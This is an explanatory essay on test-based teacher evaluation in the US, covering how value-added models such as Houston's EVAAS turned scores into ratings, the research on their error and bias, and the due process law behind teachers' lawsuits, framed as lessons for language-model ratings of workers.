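# What litigation over algorithmic teacher ratings teaches about AI evaluation of workers

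## Teacher ratings, worker ratings and the law that governs them

Test-based teacher evaluation rates schoolteachers partly by how much their students' test scores rise. Most US states adopted it between 2009 and 2015, and many attached consequences for tenure, pay or dismissal. A statistical model often produced part of the rating, and teachers went to court over its errors and secrecy. Some employers now assess staff with a far more general tool, the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to read and write prose. The teacher disputes left many statistical findings and a smaller number of court rulings. How much of this applies to the newer tool depends on how the two kinds of rating work and on who the employer is.

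### Why states turned to test scores

Before 2009, the evaluation of a US teacher was usually a brief formality. *The Widget Effect* (Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) examined 12 school districts in four states for the New Teacher Project, a non-profit. Districts with two ratings gave "satisfactory" to more than 99 percent of teachers. Districts with a longer scale put 94 percent in the top two categories and fewer than 1 percent at the bottom. Most evaluations were based on one or two classroom visits totalling an hour or less. Yet 81 percent of the administrators and 58 percent of the teachers surveyed said that a tenured teacher at their school was performing poorly. At least half of the districts had not dismissed a single non-probationary teacher for poor performance in five years.

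This was good evidence that the old ratings carried almost no information, but not that test scores would do better. The report did, however, recommend rating teachers by how effectively they promoted student achievement.

*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the federal government pushed states to reform teacher evaluation. Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant competition that the Obama administration ran while a recession strained state budgets, awarded points to states that used student outcomes to evaluate teachers and then used the evaluations in personnel decisions. The administration also offered states waivers from the No Child Left Behind Act, under which every student was supposed to reach proficiency by 2014, if they committed to evaluation reform. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, carried out major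 reforms.

The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research group that favours rigorous evaluation, counted the states that required objective measures of student achievement in teacher evaluations. The count rose from 15 in 2009 to 43, including the District of Columbia, in 2015 (*State of the States 2015*, 2015).

### What a poor rating could cost

By the 2015 peak, student growth was the key factor in teacher evaluations in 16 states, and an "ineffective" rating made a teacher eligible for dismissal in 28 (Education Week, 2015). Teachers had traditionally earned tenure, which is lasting protection against dismissal without cause, by completing three years on the job. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 22 states considered performance in tenure decisions by 2020, and 23 tied pay to it at least in part by 2022. In Tennessee, for example,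 rules that began in 2011–12 require five years in the classroom for tenure, with ratings above expectations in both the fourth and the fifth. The ratings combine classroom observations with an estimate based on test scores.

Few teachers received the lowest rating. Kraft and Gilmour, in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, compiled results from 24 states that had adopted major reforms and found that in the vast majority, the share of teachers rated unsatisfactory was still below 1 percent. The share rated below "proficient", a wider group, ranged from 0.7 percent in one state to 28.7 percent in another. State scoring rules explain some of this leniency. The National Council on Teacher Quality looked at the 30 states where student growth had to be at least a significant factor in ratings and found that in 28 of them, a teacher with a poor growth score could still be rated effective overall, according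 to Spaces4Learning's *Despite Reforms, Most States Allow Teachers to Earn Effective Ratings* (2017).

Dismissal counts alone understate the stakes. Bleiberg and colleagues note that teachers generally saw dismissal as a real threat and that those with ratings below satisfactory left at higher rates. National surveys also showed that teachers' job satisfaction, autonomy and sense of job security fell, with no rise in pay to compensate.

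### The retreat since 2015

Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act in 2015, and the federal incentives ended with the old law. NCTQ's *State of the States 2019* (2019) treats that year as the turning point. Loewus (2017) reported that six states (Alaska, Arkansas, Kansas, Kentucky, North Carolina and Oklahoma) had dropped their requirements by November 2017. Indiana, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oregon followed between 2019 and 2022, which left 30 states with such requirements, according to NCTQ's *State of the States 2022* (2022). Nineteen of those 30 fixed the weight of student growth in the final rating, at between 10 and 50 percent.

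Illinois is the clearest recent case. Its 2010 law required every evaluation to include student growth. In May 2025 the state House voted 92 to 21 to end the mandate, with support from both teachers' unions and school management groups, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* (2025). The governor signed the bill on June 30, 2025, and it took effect the next day, according to the law firm Franczek's *Illinois Has Eliminated The School Code's Mandate That Teacher And Principal Evaluations*. Districts may still use growth data. A follow-up bill, which reached the governor in June 2026 according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), covers districts where the two sides cannot agree on whether to keep the growth component. In those districts, the bill would remove the component unless a collective agreement already provides for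 it.

Either 28 or 29 states still have a requirement in 2026, provided no other state has changed its law since NCTQ published *Teacher Evaluation*. That undated overview lists 21 states and the District of Columbia without a requirement, which leaves 29 states. It does not show whether the Illinois repeal is already included in the count. If the repeal is not included, 28 states remain.

Even this figure only roughly indicates how many teachers are still rated by a statistical model. NCTQ counts district tests and learning targets for a particular class as "student growth", and neither needs such a model. In 2022, only 23 states explicitly required or allowed the use of statewide test results, but a district in a state without a mandate can often choose to use test scores anyway. In *Student Growth Models*, Mills (2025) found value-added models still in frequent use across the states, for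 purposes including school accountability and extra help for struggling students as well as teacher evaluation.

The retreat was partly political and partly a response to the ratings themselves. A North Carolina official quoted by Education Week (2019) said teachers were too worried about losing their jobs to use the growth data to improve. In Chicago, researchers found that Black teachers in schools with many low-income students were more likely to get poor ratings under the new system, according to Chalkbeat. A 2024 report commissioned by the Illinois education board cited influences on learning outside teachers' control, such as family problems and ill health, and recommended that the state drop test scores from evaluations or give them less weight. Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight*, by a participant in the federal effort, credits the reforms with better decisions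 in some districts but concedes that their unpopularity contributed to a backlash against a strong federal role in schools generally.

Bleiberg and colleagues used differences in when states adopted the teacher evaluation reforms to separate the reforms' effect from other trends. On average, they found no effect on achievement in mathematics or English, or on high school graduation or college enrolment. Their estimates in the journal version (2025) are precise enough to rule out average gains in student test scores as small as 0.017 standard deviations.

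Some places did much better than the average. Taylor finds that Tennessee's new evaluations raised teachers' effect on test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that the tougher tenure rule added another 0.023 for new teachers subject to it. The tenure figure is probably more reliable, because it compares new teachers with tenured colleagues who were evaluated the same way at the same time. The evaluation figure depends on a comparison with earlier years, when other things in Tennessee's schools may also have been different. In *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, Wyckoff (2026) counts Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington among the successes, and reports little or no gain in Houston and 44 state systems. Wyckoff blames implementation more than design.

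None of this shows whether an individual teacher's rating was right. A rating system can raise average performance while mislabeling many people, since the threat of a bad rating may spur effort whether or not the ratings are accurate. It can also be accurate and change nothing if nobody acts on it. The lawsuits were about individual ratings, and assessing those requires looking at how the system produces them.

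### Two kinds of automated rating

A value-added model estimates a teacher's effect on test scores by comparing students' results with the results predicted for them, mainly from their earlier scores. If a class does better than predicted, the difference counts toward the teacher's rating. The weakness is that the rating also includes the effects of anything else that changed the scores and that the prediction missed. Some states use a simpler measure, the student growth percentile, which ranks each student among students with similar past scores. A teacher's growth score summarises the ranks of the class.

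A language-model rating is a score, rank or written appraisal of a worker that a large language model produces from records of the work, such as transcripts of a call-centre agent's conversations or a programmer's code. An employer or software supplier writes instructions in ordinary language instead of designing an equation for the job. The instructions might ask the model to grade from 1 to 5 how well the agent dealt with a complaint, and the model generates an answer, often with reasons. The method doesn't need a standardised test or years of past results, so an employer can apply it to almost any job that produces written records.

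A value-added model infers a teacher's effect from students' test scores, without using any record of the teaching itself. A language model typically judges a record of the work against a description of good work, much as a principal does when observing a lesson. Some of its errors should therefore resemble a human observer's.

Two terms from measurement theory apply to both teacher and worker ratings. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. Validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. If a school measures its pupils' feet on Monday and again on Friday, the two sets of numbers will agree almost perfectly, so foot length is a highly reliable measure. If the school then uses foot length to rate how well each child reads, the measure is still reliable but has no validity for that purpose. It may look valid for a while, because foot length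 and reading scores both rise with age.

Averaging several measurements reduces chance error and so improves reliability, but it doesn't make a measure valid. A school can't measure reading with a tape measure, however often it uses one. Validity does depend on reliability, however, because a score that consists mostly of chance cannot be a valid measure of anything.

### What the law asks of public and private employers

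Teachers' unions brought more than a dozen suits over test-based ratings in state and federal courts, including the Houston case described in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). Many of the arguments in such suits rest on the US Constitution, which teachers can invoke against their employer because it is a public body. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the clause binds public school districts because they exercise state power. It ordinarily does not bind private companies, a limit lawyers call the state action requirement. If a private company dismissed an employee because of a mistaken score from the same software a school district used, the employee would have no due process claim.

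A public employee who objects to losing a job must also have a property interest in it, meaning a legal entitlement to keep it and not just a hope of doing so. A teacher whose contract the district can end only for cause has this interest, but a probationary teacher whose one-year contract runs out generally does not. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), where a state university had declined to rehire an assistant professor after one year.

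Procedural due process requires a government body to give notice and a meaningful hearing before it takes away a person's property interest. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that an employee with a property interest in the job must be told the charges, receive an explanation of the employer's evidence and have a chance to respond, all before being dismissed. To decide what further process the employer must provide, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's own interests, including cost. Because the risk of a mistake is partly a statistical matter, a model's error rate can bear directly on the legal argument.

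Substantive due process bars wholly arbitrary government action, no matter how good the hearing was. Unless a fundamental right is at issue, courts apply rational-basis review, which upholds a measure if it could reasonably be thought to serve a legitimate aim. A crude or frequently mistaken rating system can pass this lenient test. A teacher who complains that the model is inaccurate is therefore in a quite different legal position from one who complains of having no way to check the score, even if both received the same score from the same software.

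Most private employees in the United States work at will. Either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, except a reason that a statute or contract forbids, such as race or union activity. Only Montana has abandoned this default. An inaccurate rating does not in itself give an at-will worker grounds for a claim, because the employer did not need a rating to dismiss the worker. A union contract may give some private workers more protection by requiring just cause for dismissal. An arbitrator can then consider whether a rating is credible, but this protection lasts only as long as the contract.

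A lesson from the teacher cases might not transfer to AI evaluation of workers for two reasons. A statistical finding may hold only for models that infer a teacher's effect from test scores, and a ruling may hold only for public employees with a property interest in their jobs. The question is which findings and rulings are limited in these ways and which apply to any automated rating of a person's work, regardless of the scoring method or the employer.

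## How test scores became a teacher's rating

Turning the gap between students' actual and predicted scores into a label such as "ineffective" takes several steps. Houston's system is well documented, partly because it was challenged in federal court. Between 2011 and 2015 the district used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a proprietary model licensed from the software company SAS.

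### From past scores to a class average

The simplest value-added equation uses one past score per student:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *t* + *e*

Here *y* is the student's score this year and *x* is that student's score last year. The predicted score is *a* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* come from the scores of all the students in the system. The teacher's effect, *t*, is the same for every student in the class. Everything else that affected the score is in *e*, including luck, illness on test day and help at home.

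Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.8. A student who scored 60 last year has a predicted score of 10 + 48 = 58. If the student then scores 51, the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is −7. A single residual provides almost no information about the teacher, because there is no way to tell how much of it is *t* and how much is *e*. Averaging over a class helps, since the students' individual luck tends to cancel out while the teacher's effect remains. But the effects of class-wide events, such as a flu outbreak in test week, also remain.

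The two years' scores must also be comparable. For tests in consecutive grades, EVAAS uses the student's rank among all test-takers to convert each score to a scale called normal curve equivalents, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21. In its technical guide to the version used in Tennessee, SAS (2023) gives the example of a score of 322. About 43.5 percent of students scored lower and 3.4 percent got exactly that score. Adding half of the second group to the first puts the student at the 45.2nd percentile, which converts to 47.46. SAS prefers this scale to percentiles because a ten-point difference means the same amount anywhere on it, so the model can subtract and average the scores.

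### Allowing for chance

In a class of seven, the smallest for which Houston produced a score, two students having a bad day can pull the average down a long way. Value-added models usually deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each class average towards that of the average teacher. In the simplest case, the model multiplies the class average by a fraction *r*:

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *S*/*n*)

*T* is the variance of teachers' true effects, *S* is the variance of individual students' results around their own teacher's effect, and *n* is the number of students. If *T* is 20 and *S* is 100, then *r* = *T* / (*T* + *S*/*n*) is 20 / (20 + 100/20) = 0.8 for a class of 20 and about 0.58 for a class of seven. An average residual of −5 therefore shrinks to −4 in the larger class and to about −2.9 in the smaller one.

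EVAAS applies the same principle with much larger equations. Houston Independent School District's *Campus and Teacher Report Q&A* (2012) told teachers that the method "assumes a teacher is average until the evidence shows otherwise". Dallas Independent School District's *Computing School and Classroom Effective Indices* describes a similar adjustment to the district's school ratings. Shrinkage protects teachers from extreme scores that are due to luck, but it also gives an outstanding teacher with few students a score close to average.

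Some chance error remains after shrinkage. Its typical size is the standard error, which in the simple case equals the square root of *T*(1 − *r*). That gives 2 points for the class of 20 and 2.9 for the class of seven. These figures are invented but realistic for Houston, where teachers' gains ran from about −15 to 15 points and standard errors from 1 to 4, according to Houston Independent School District's *EVAAS "Myth Busters"*.

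### Three ways to make the comparison

The equation above is a covariate-adjustment model, which adjusts this year's score for facts about the student that were known beforehand. The designers choose which facts to include as *x*. These may be past scores alone, or past scores together with poverty, disability and other characteristics.

EVAAS includes a model of this kind for subjects that students don't take every year, and Houston used it for end-of-course exams such as Algebra I and Biology. It requires at least three past scores for each student, from any subject, and gives more weight to the scores that better predict the exam result. SAS estimates the weights by comparing students who had the same teacher. Otherwise, if strong teachers tended to get strong students, the predicted scores would include part of the teachers' effect.

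For annual tests in grades 3 to 8, EVAAS uses a second, "layered" model that analyses several years and subjects together. It treats a fifth-grader's mathematics score as the average for that test, plus the effects of the student's third-, fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers, plus a remainder. Earlier teachers' effects count in full in later years. If two teachers split the fifth-grade teaching 80 to 20, the model divides the fifth-grade effect in the same proportion.

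One reason for this complexity is that many students have missing scores. In an example from SAS, ten students have an average gain of 5.8 points. If two of the previous year's scores are removed, one simple method of calculating the gain gives 6.9 and another gives 4.6. The EVAAS method still gives 5.8, because it uses the correlation between the two years' scores to allow for the gaps. But teachers' scores are still sensitive to the data. When SAS recalculated Tennessee's 2014–15 teacher scores without the previous year's tests, only 57 percent stayed in the same category.

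Neither EVAAS model adjusts directly for poverty or other background characteristics. SAS argues that the models don't have to, because a lasting disadvantage already shows in a student's past scores. This argument is reasonable for influences that stay the same from year to year, but it doesn't cover a parent's job loss in the year of the test or a disadvantage that grows as the child gets older.

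Student growth percentiles rank students against others with similar past scores instead of estimating a gain in points. A teacher's growth score is usually the mean or median of the class's percentile ranks. In its basic form, the method controls only for past scores. Houston used a similar method, called "comparative growth", alongside EVAAS. Stevens (2016) explains in *Teacher Appraisal and Development System End-of-Year Report, 2014–2015* that the district compared each student with all Houston students who had started at the same score.

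New York's version of growth percentiles borrowed from covariate adjustment by predicting a score for each student with some allowance for poverty, disability and limited English. Under this method, a high-achieving student could lower a teacher's rating despite a nearly perfect test. In *Matter of Lederman v King*, the trial judge, McDonough (2016), described a fourth-grader with a predicted mathematics score of 399. The child answered 64 of 66 questions correctly but scored 377, so the teacher received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that student.

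### Houston's Teacher Gain Index

Houston did not rate teachers on the EVAAS gain itself. It first calculated a Teacher Gain Index:

index = (teacher's gain − district reference gain) / standard error

The reference gain is the district's own gain in the same subject and grade. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), described the comparison as one with the statewide average, but the district's own documents use the district average. For teachers with several grades or subjects, the district used a combined index. It then sorted the results into five categories, which Grier (2015), in *Teacher Appraisal and Development System End of Year Report, 2013–2014*, set out with the same cut points as the court:

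| Teacher Gain Index | Level | Category | Progress compared with the district average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 5 | Well above | Decidedly more |
| 1 to just under 2 | 4 | Above | More |
| −1 to just under 1 | 3 | No detectable difference | Not detectably different |
| −2 to just under −1 | 2 | Below | Less |
| Under −2 | 1 | Well below | Decidedly less |

This example uses the same invented class of 20, with a shrinkage factor of 0.8 and a standard error of 2. The predictions already reflect average growth in the district, so the reference gain is zero. The two columns below differ by one point on one student's test.

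| Step | One point lower | One point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 20 residuals | −100.5 | −99.5 |
| Class average | −5.025 | −4.975 |
| After shrinkage | −4.02 | −3.98 |
| Divided by the standard error | −2.01 | −1.99 |
| Category | Well below | Below |

One point is less than the gap between neighbouring scores, which in SAS's Tennessee example is about 1.8 points near the middle of the test. The smallest possible improvement by one student would therefore be enough to change the teacher's label. The index is constructed to have a standard error of 1, so the gap between −2.01 and −1.99 is one-fiftieth of the typical chance error. The economist Jesse Rothstein, an expert witness for the Houston teachers, wrote that there was "no meaningful difference" between these two scores. Any cut point has this problem, and the harm it does depends on the consequences attached to the label.

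Dividing by the standard error produces an index that measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher differs from average, not how large the difference is. The SAS (2020) glossary describes the growth index as an indicator of certainty and the growth measure as the estimate of growth itself. A teacher whose students fall 2.5 points short, with a standard error of 1, gets an index of −2.5 and the label "well below". A teacher whose students fall 7 points short, with a standard error of 4, gets an index of −1.75 and the better label "below".

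The index therefore depends heavily on class size. With the variances used above, an average residual of −5 produces an index of −1.01 for seven students, −2.00 for 20 and −2.98 for 40. Being more cautious about small classes is sensible, but it makes "decidedly less progress" a misleading description of the lowest category. By 2014–15 the district had changed the wording to "significant evidence that students did not meet the growth standard", which fits the calculation better.

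### Cut points and fixed shares

New York decided in advance what percentage of teachers would get each label. According to evidence from Aaron Pallas, a Columbia University professor who supported Sheri Lederman in the New York case, 7 percent were to be highly effective, 77 percent effective, 9 percent developing and 7 percent ineffective. Even if every student in the state learned twice as much the following year, 7 percent of teachers would still receive an ineffective growth rating. McDonough accepted that the state had fixed the percentages beforehand, and this weighed heavily in the decision on Lederman's rating.

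Older evaluations had found almost no differences between teachers. A quota guarantees that teachers' ratings will differ, whether or not the differences between the teachers are large enough to matter. Even if all teachers were almost equally good, 7 percent would still be rated "ineffective".

Houston's cut points did not fix the share of teachers at each level. Grier reported that the share at the lowest EVAAS level fell from 24 percent in 2012–13 to 19 percent in 2013–14, while the share at the highest level rose from 16 to 21 percent. If teachers had been nearly alike, or the estimates very imprecise, almost everyone could have been placed in the middle category.

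The Houston ratings were still relative. Because the index compares each teacher with the district average, an equal improvement in every classroom would leave all the scores unchanged. A district can avoid this by measuring growth against a fixed year, as Houston did until 2012 using the 2006 distribution of Texas scores. When it switched to the current year's distribution, it warned schools to expect "far more red across the district", with red indicating low growth. Part of that change came from a harder test and part from the new benchmark, and both could lower ratings even if no teacher had become worse.

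### Why one correction can change other teachers' scores

If a school's records link a teacher to the wrong students, the district must recalculate more than that teacher's score to correct the mistake. The predictions, the reference gain and the variances that determine shrinkage all come from everyone's data, so correcting one class changes figures used in every other teacher's score.

These effects are usually tiny. If a correction raises one teacher's gain by 4 points in a grade with 400 teachers, the average gain rises by 0.01 point. The index of a colleague with a standard error of 2 then falls by 0.005, which matters only if that index was almost exactly on a cut point.

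In the layered model, a correction can have larger effects on the ratings of teachers who share students. If it raises the estimated effect of a fourth-grade teacher, the model must divide those students' fifth-grade scores differently between that teacher and their fifth-grade teacher. The fifth-grade teacher's rating can change even though nobody changed the data for that class.

A growth-percentile system ranks students against each other, so when one student moves up, another moves down. If fixed shares of teachers must receive each rating, a teacher can leave the bottom 7 percent only if another teacher enters it.

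Houston told teachers who asked for a recalculation that any new analysis "can only occur at the system level". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted a fuller version of this answer, which added that the district would have to pay for the whole analysis again and that other teachers' reports might change. The answer later became important to the ruling on teachers' right to check their scores.

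### What the score counted for

The EVAAS level counted toward one of the three parts of a teacher's appraisal. An appraiser rated each teacher from 1 to 4 on the first two parts, instructional practice (mostly through classroom observation) and professional expectations. The third part, student performance, combined EVAAS with measures such as comparative growth. Most teachers had no value-added score in their appraisal, because many grades and subjects lacked suitable tests. Grier reported that 3,142 of the 10,778 teachers appraised in 2013–14 had one.

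From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up about 50 percent of the overall rating for those teachers. The district applied this weight through lookup tables instead of adding up points. If the invented teacher had a combined rating of 2 for practice and expectations and a level of 3 on the other student measures, an index of −1.99 would give a student performance rating of 2 and an overall rating of "needs improvement". An index of −2.01 would give a student performance rating of 1 and an overall rating of "ineffective", so one point on one child's test could decide the overall rating.

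The tables also gave a low score more influence than "50 percent" suggests. Of the 564 teachers at the lowest EVAAS level whose appraisals included the score, appraisers gave 69 percent one of the top two ratings for instructional practice, but only about 1 percent were rated effective overall.

In 2014–15 Houston cut the weight of student performance to 30 percent, with 50 percent for instructional practice and 20 percent for professional expectations. Value-added could count for no more than 20 percent. The district also replaced the lookup tables with a weighted sum, in which a total from 1.5 to 2.4 meant "needs improvement". If the invented teacher were rated 2 for practice and 3 for expectations, crossing the −2 cut point would change the EVAAS label, but the overall rating would still be "needs improvement".

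## How often the teacher ratings were wrong

Nobody knows a teacher's true effect on test scores, so researchers can't count the wrong ratings directly. Instead, they have compared teachers' ratings in different years, estimated teachers' "effects" on things no teacher can change, and checked whether past ratings predict the results of new classes.

Chance error comes from luck, such as which students are ill on test day, and it tends to cancel out over more students and years. Systematic bias pushes a teacher's score the same way every time, so more data won't remove it. This can happen when a principal always gives a teacher the most troubled students. Mistakes in the records or code can push a score either way, but someone can correct them once they are found.

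### Chance and the Houston cut points

Houston gave teachers with an index under −2 the lowest label, "well below". If a teacher's true effect is exactly average, and the chance error in the index follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard error of 1, the index will fall below −2 about 2.3 percent of the time. A district with 4,000 such teachers would label about 91 of them "well below" each year, and about 91 others "well above".

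Most of the 91 would be different people each year. If the errors in different years are independent, an average teacher has about a 21 percent chance of getting the lowest label at least once in ten years. A district that acts on a single year's rating will therefore affect many more than 91 average teachers over time.

The district could use a stricter cut point, but it would miss more of the teachers who are weak. The table shows how likely teachers with different true positions are to fall below each of two Houston cut points.

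| True position, in standard errors from average | Chance of an index under −1 | Chance of an index under −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly average) | 16% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 50% | 16% |
| −2 | 84% | 50% |
| −3 | 98% | 84% |

The 2.3 percent figure is approximate. Shrinkage lowers it, to about 1.3 percent in the invented class of 20 used earlier. Events that affect a whole class can raise it by much more if the standard error doesn't allow for them.

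### How far scores moved from one year to the next

Comparing the same teachers' scores from year to year is one way to find out how much these events matter. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison for mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts, using only teachers with at least 15 tested students. A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's scores predicted the next year's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all. The year-to-year correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5 for elementary teachers and between 0.3 and 0.7 for middle school teachers, who usually teach more students.

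Only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there again the next, and about a tenth had dropped to the bottom fifth. Of the teachers who started in the bottom fifth, about a third stayed there and about a tenth rose to the top fifth. Random scores would have put 20 percent in each group, so the scores contained some information, but not much. McCaffrey and colleagues cite similar results from Chicago, where 36 percent of teachers in the lowest quarter stayed there the following year and 35 percent moved into the top half.

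They split the variation in scores into three parts, which determine the correlation:

year-to-year correlation = *L* / (*L* + *C* + *S*/*n*)

*L* is the variance of teachers' lasting effects, and *C* is the variance of everything that affects a whole class for one year. *S*/*n* is the chance error from individual students, as in the shrinkage formula. In Florida, *S*/*n* made up 30 to 60 percent of the total. *L* made up about half of the rest in elementary schools and about 70 percent of it in middle schools.

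*C* includes bad luck, such as one disruptive student or a test that happened to skip the topics the teacher had stressed, as well as real changes in how well the person taught that year. The data could not separate the two, and changes in teachers' experience, qualifications and training explained less than 1 percent of *C* in elementary schools. A year of worse teaching can fairly count in that year's bonus, but it is weaker grounds for dismissal, which depends on how the person is likely to teach in future.

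In the invented class of 20, the variance was 20 for teachers' effects and 5 for the luck of individual students. If half of the teacher variance is lasting and half is specific to one class in one year, roughly as in Florida's elementary schools, the correlation is 10 / (10 + 10 + 5) = 0.4. A teacher whose lasting effect is exactly average would then fall below the −2 cut point about 10 percent of the time, because the standard error of 2 accounts only for the luck of individual students. Among 4,000 such teachers, about 390 a year would fall below it instead of 91, although some of them would have taught worse than usual that year.

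### What more years of data can do

Averaging over several years reduces both *C* and *S*/*n*, and is the best practical remedy for chance error. With two years, the stability of the Florida scores, which corresponds to the correlation in the formula above, rose to about 0.45 for elementary teachers and 0.56 for middle school teachers. With three years, it reached about 0.55 and 0.66. But under a three-year average, a teacher who has improved greatly this year is still rated partly on the results of the two years before.

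Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated how often this kind of noise would cause a rating system to misclassify teachers. They used formulas and typical figures for the upper elementary grades, not counts of real mistakes. A system can err by singling out an average teacher or by overlooking one who is far from average. They estimated that comparisons of a teacher with the average would have an error rate of about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three.

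The improvement is about what one would expect if the errors in different years were independent, since the standard error then shrinks with the square root of the number of years. By the same calculation, the error rate would be about 19 percent with five years of data and 11 percent with ten. Few districts could wait that long, and new teachers don't have that many years of data when they come up for tenure.

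These rates are much higher than Houston's 2.3 percent because they give weight to overlooked weak teachers as well as to false alarms. A cut point that rarely flags an average teacher will miss many weak ones, as the table above shows. Schochet and Chiang calculate lower overall false positive and false negative rates, between 10 and 20 percent.

For Florida teachers with fewer than five tested students, McCaffrey and colleagues found average standard errors between 0.46 and 0.92 standard deviations of student scores. Most estimates of the spread of teachers' effects are between 0.10 and 0.30, so the error was larger than the differences the score was supposed to measure.

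### Teachers' "effects" on height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) applied value-added models to students' height, which teachers cannot plausibly influence. The study used records of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York City, whose schools had measured their height every year as part of a fitness assessment. With a type of model that districts often use, a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.65 inches to a fourth-grader's height. That is 0.22 standard deviations of height, not far below the 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English.

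The correlation between a teacher's height scores in different years was close to zero. It would have been higher if principals had kept giving fast-growing children to the same teachers. The correlation between height scores and achievement scores was also close to zero. More than 60 percent of schools seemed to group students by past achievement, but Bitler and colleagues found little sign of grouping by height.

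Chance differences among individual children explained only part of the spread in height "effects". When the researchers shuffled students among teachers at random, the spread was significantly smaller than in the real classes. Something that affected whole classes for a single year must have widened the spread in the real classes. For example, staff may have measured some classes differently on the day.

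The "effects" disappeared when Bitler and colleagues used several years of classes per teacher and a model with a separate term for class-wide events. That model multiplies the class average by *L* / (*L* + *C* + *S*/*n*), while the simpler one multiplies it by (*L* + *C*) / (*L* + *C* + *S*/*n*). For the invented class of 20, the fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.4, so a class average of −5 becomes −2 instead of −4.

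The height result is strong evidence against using one year's score from the simpler model to judge a teacher. It doesn't prove that value-added scores are worthless, as is sometimes claimed, because teachers' achievement scores were positively correlated across years, unlike their height scores. Bitler and colleagues note that models with the extra term are relatively rare outside research, partly because districts often want a separate score for each year.

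### Whether schools' choice of students biased the scores

Suppose a principal gives a patient teacher, whose teaching is exactly average, the children who are having a hard year at home. Because of that hard year, the children score on average 4 points lower than their past results predict. With 20 students, shrinkage turns −4 into −3.2, and dividing by the standard error of 2 gives an index of −1.6, or "below". With 40 students, the index is about −2.4, or "well below". More data make this rating less accurate because they reduce the standard error but not the bias.

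Jesse Rothstein, later the Houston teachers' expert witness, devised a test for this problem in 2010. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what students learned in fourth grade. If a model shows such an effect anyway, the school must have assigned students to teachers in a way related to their fourth-grade gains. Rothstein found these effects in North Carolina with several common models and concluded that the models did not adequately account for how schools assign students to teachers.

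Other researchers questioned Rothstein's test. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, showed that it performs poorly in small samples, and that neither Rothstein's version nor Kinsler's own alternative works well when the equation for student achievement is wrong. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* reports large "effects" of future teachers even when students are assigned to classrooms at random. It also points out that sorting students by last year's scores need not bias the ratings if the model adjusts for those scores. Rothstein's test can therefore provide good evidence of sorting but not of bias.

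High year-to-year correlations don't rule out bias, and may even result from it. One of the three models that McCaffrey and colleagues compared in Florida had clearly higher correlations than the others. They suspected this was partly because some teachers always got the "better" students and the model, which used only one past score, didn't fully adjust for this. If a district rated teachers by their classes' raw average scores, the ratings would probably be very stable, because schools tend to give each teacher similar students every year.

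### Whether past ratings predicted new results

The best evidence for value-added scores comes from experiments that tested their predictions. Bitler and colleagues describe one by Kane and Staiger (2008), who randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within Los Angeles schools so that principals could not give some teachers easier classes. The teachers' earlier value-added scores were generally unbiased predictors of how their new students did. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, a larger study funded by the Gates Foundation, also used random assignment and found the same.

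These experiments are hard to dismiss because they tested real ratings against real results. But they compared teachers within the same school, while Houston's index compared each teacher with the whole district. Any advantage of working at a particular school could therefore still affect a teacher's score.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tested value-added ratings for bias using school and tax records for more than one million children. The tax records included information about parents' circumstances that the value-added model had not used. They also looked at what happened to scores when teachers moved. Suppose one of a grade's four teachers is replaced by someone rated 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the ratings are right, the grade's average score should rise by 0.05 standard deviations. If the higher rating only reflected easier students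 at the previous school, the average should rise by less. Chetty and colleagues found that models that control for students' past scores showed little of this bias, which they call forecast bias.

In a companion paper, they found that students assigned to teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. This is the most important finding in support of the scores because it counters the suspicion that such teachers only drill children for the test.

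Rothstein (2017), in a comment also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced both sets of results with North Carolina data but disputed what they meant. When teachers moved, the preparation of incoming students also tended to change, so a rise in scores was not necessarily due to the new teacher. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10 to 35 percent of the variance of teachers' true effects. The square roots of these figures imply a typical bias about a third to three-fifths as large as the typical difference between a teacher and the average, which would be enough to change many labels.

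Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected the criticism in a reply. They used simulations to argue that Rothstein's way of filling in missing data itself creates bias, and that the test that seemed to show a flaw in their method would also reject valid research designs. Economists have not fully settled the dispute. Four years later, Bitler and colleagues still described the evidence on bias from sorting as mixed.

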